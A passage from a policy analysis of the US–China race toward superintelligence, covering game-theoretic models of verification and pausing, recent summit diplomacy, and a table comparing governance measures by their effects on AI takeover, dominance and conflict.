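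Verification can make restraint stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, while cheating is worth 11 if the rival doesn't notice and 1 if the rival notices in time and races too. If the chance of being noticed is d, cheating is worth 11 − 10d on average, so a chance above 10% is enough to deter it. If undetected cheating were worth 20, the chance would have to exceed about 53%.

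### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a rival is keeping its promise may also learn how to attack it. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason that arms control is rare. Agreements work best for technologies that are easy to tell apart from civilian ones and that the economy doesn't yet depend on.

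Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but think superintelligence passes them. They argue that building it would take enormous data centres, which satellites can detect, and that countries could keep those sites separate from the ones that run military AI. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. AI companies use the same kinds of chips for research as for serving customers, and satellite images can't show whether a data centre is using 0.06% or 50% of its chips for research. Katzke and Futerman concede that their argument weakens if developers can spread training over many sites or need much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

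A long pause would also become easier to break over time. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, even if companies use little of it for research. By the same formulas, a company that followed the common rule for three years and then secretly went back to using half its chips for research could finish in about three months. An inspector who visited twice a year might arrive too late. Limiting data centre construction as well would reduce this danger, but it would also limit useful AI services.

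### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, from May 2026, calculates when a state would choose to pause for purely selfish reasons. Two states compete to build superintelligence. A state that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which removes this risk but makes it less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control costs both states C. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when C is at least

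(W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

If the rival races, pausing is better when C is at least

(0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

L is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. With W = 1, a safe defeat is worth nothing. With σ = 0.1 and evenly matched states, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If one state would win 88% of the time, the leader's first threshold is below zero and its second is 1.4, while the laggard's are 3.6 and 16.4.

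| How bad losing control is, compared with the value of a safe victory (C) | Evenly matched states | Leader would win 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A wide gap therefore helps a moratorium if both states are very afraid of losing control, but undermines it if they are only moderately afraid. When fear is moderate, the laggard may not stop, because it already has little chance of winning and would lose most of that chance by being careful. An agreement then has to give it another reason to stop, such as a share of the benefits.

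Making defeat less terrible also helps. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. The leader could make defeat less terrible by credibly promising to treat the loser well.

The model does not include war. In the model, a "pause" also means building superintelligence with full precautions, so one state still wins even if both pause. A moratorium of this kind could prevent a takeover and still end in dominance.

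*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. Its evidence includes the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what governments believe, and the American government has moved in both directions. In September 2026 President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, and two months later he agreed with Xi Jinping to keep humans in charge of military AI.

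### Where the diplomacy stands

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

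Such a channel could prevent some accidental wars. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. A stolen model and an AI-caused market crash would need different people on the line.

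Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Frudd reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety regulation, but repeated that whoever wins AI wins.

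The hotline and the promise about military decisions have few side effects because they do not change the gap between the leader and the laggard. They could make an accidental war less likely without helping either side dominate. For the same reason, they do little to prevent a takeover or to calm a laggard that fears being left behind.

According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. This is an argument for having a lead, though Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Leading Chinese scientists have declined to join the slowdown that Amodei and Altman want. So far this resembles the case where the leader is more willing to pause than the laggard, except that the American willingness comes from companies, not the government.

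Proposals from outside government go much further. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 40% when independent assessors estimate the risk from each company's AI and the government caps that risk. The project's *AI 2040: Plan A* adds a verified deal between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues list this plan and the philosopher William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026) among calls for international limits on superintelligence. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump and Xi have not announced any limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

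### Comparing the measures

Threats of sabotage, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, are the only measure here meant to stop a rival by force. They could make dominance less likely, and also takeover if they slow the most dangerous projects. But they could push developers to hurry and hide their work, and could lead directly to war.

| Measure | AI takeover | Winner dominance | Uncontrolled conflict |
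|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Less likely if the leader spends the extra time on safety | Likelier | Likelier if a well-armed laggard expects the gap to keep growing |
| Secrecy | Likelier, because outsiders can't check | Likelier, especially at home | Less likely until the rival finds out |
| One national project | Less likely if it slows down, likelier if it races with pooled chips | Much likelier | Likelier |
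| One international project | Probably less likely | Depends on who controls it | Less likely if the major powers join |
| Pacing by firms | Less likely, especially with a rule for all | Less likely unless a firm cheats | Slightly less likely if rivals can see the slowdown |
| Verified moratorium | Much less likely while it lasts | Less likely while it lasts, but likelier if someone breaks out | Less likely, unless one side suspects cheating |
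| Openness about capabilities | Less likely if it helps pacing, but likelier in some close races | Less likely | Fewer mistaken attacks, but more attacks on dangerous projects |
| Threats of sabotage | Less likely if they slow the race, likelier if projects hide and hurry | Less likely | Likelier |

The order in which governments adopt these measures also matters. Export controls or a national project introduced before any agreement give the laggard reason to think its position will worsen with time. If inspections and limits on the speed of AI development come first, the laggard has less to fear from the same lead. But a leader that gives up its advantage early has less to offer in return for an agreement. The United States could keep its current lead while offering to ease its chip controls in stages, as China opens its largest data centres to inspection.
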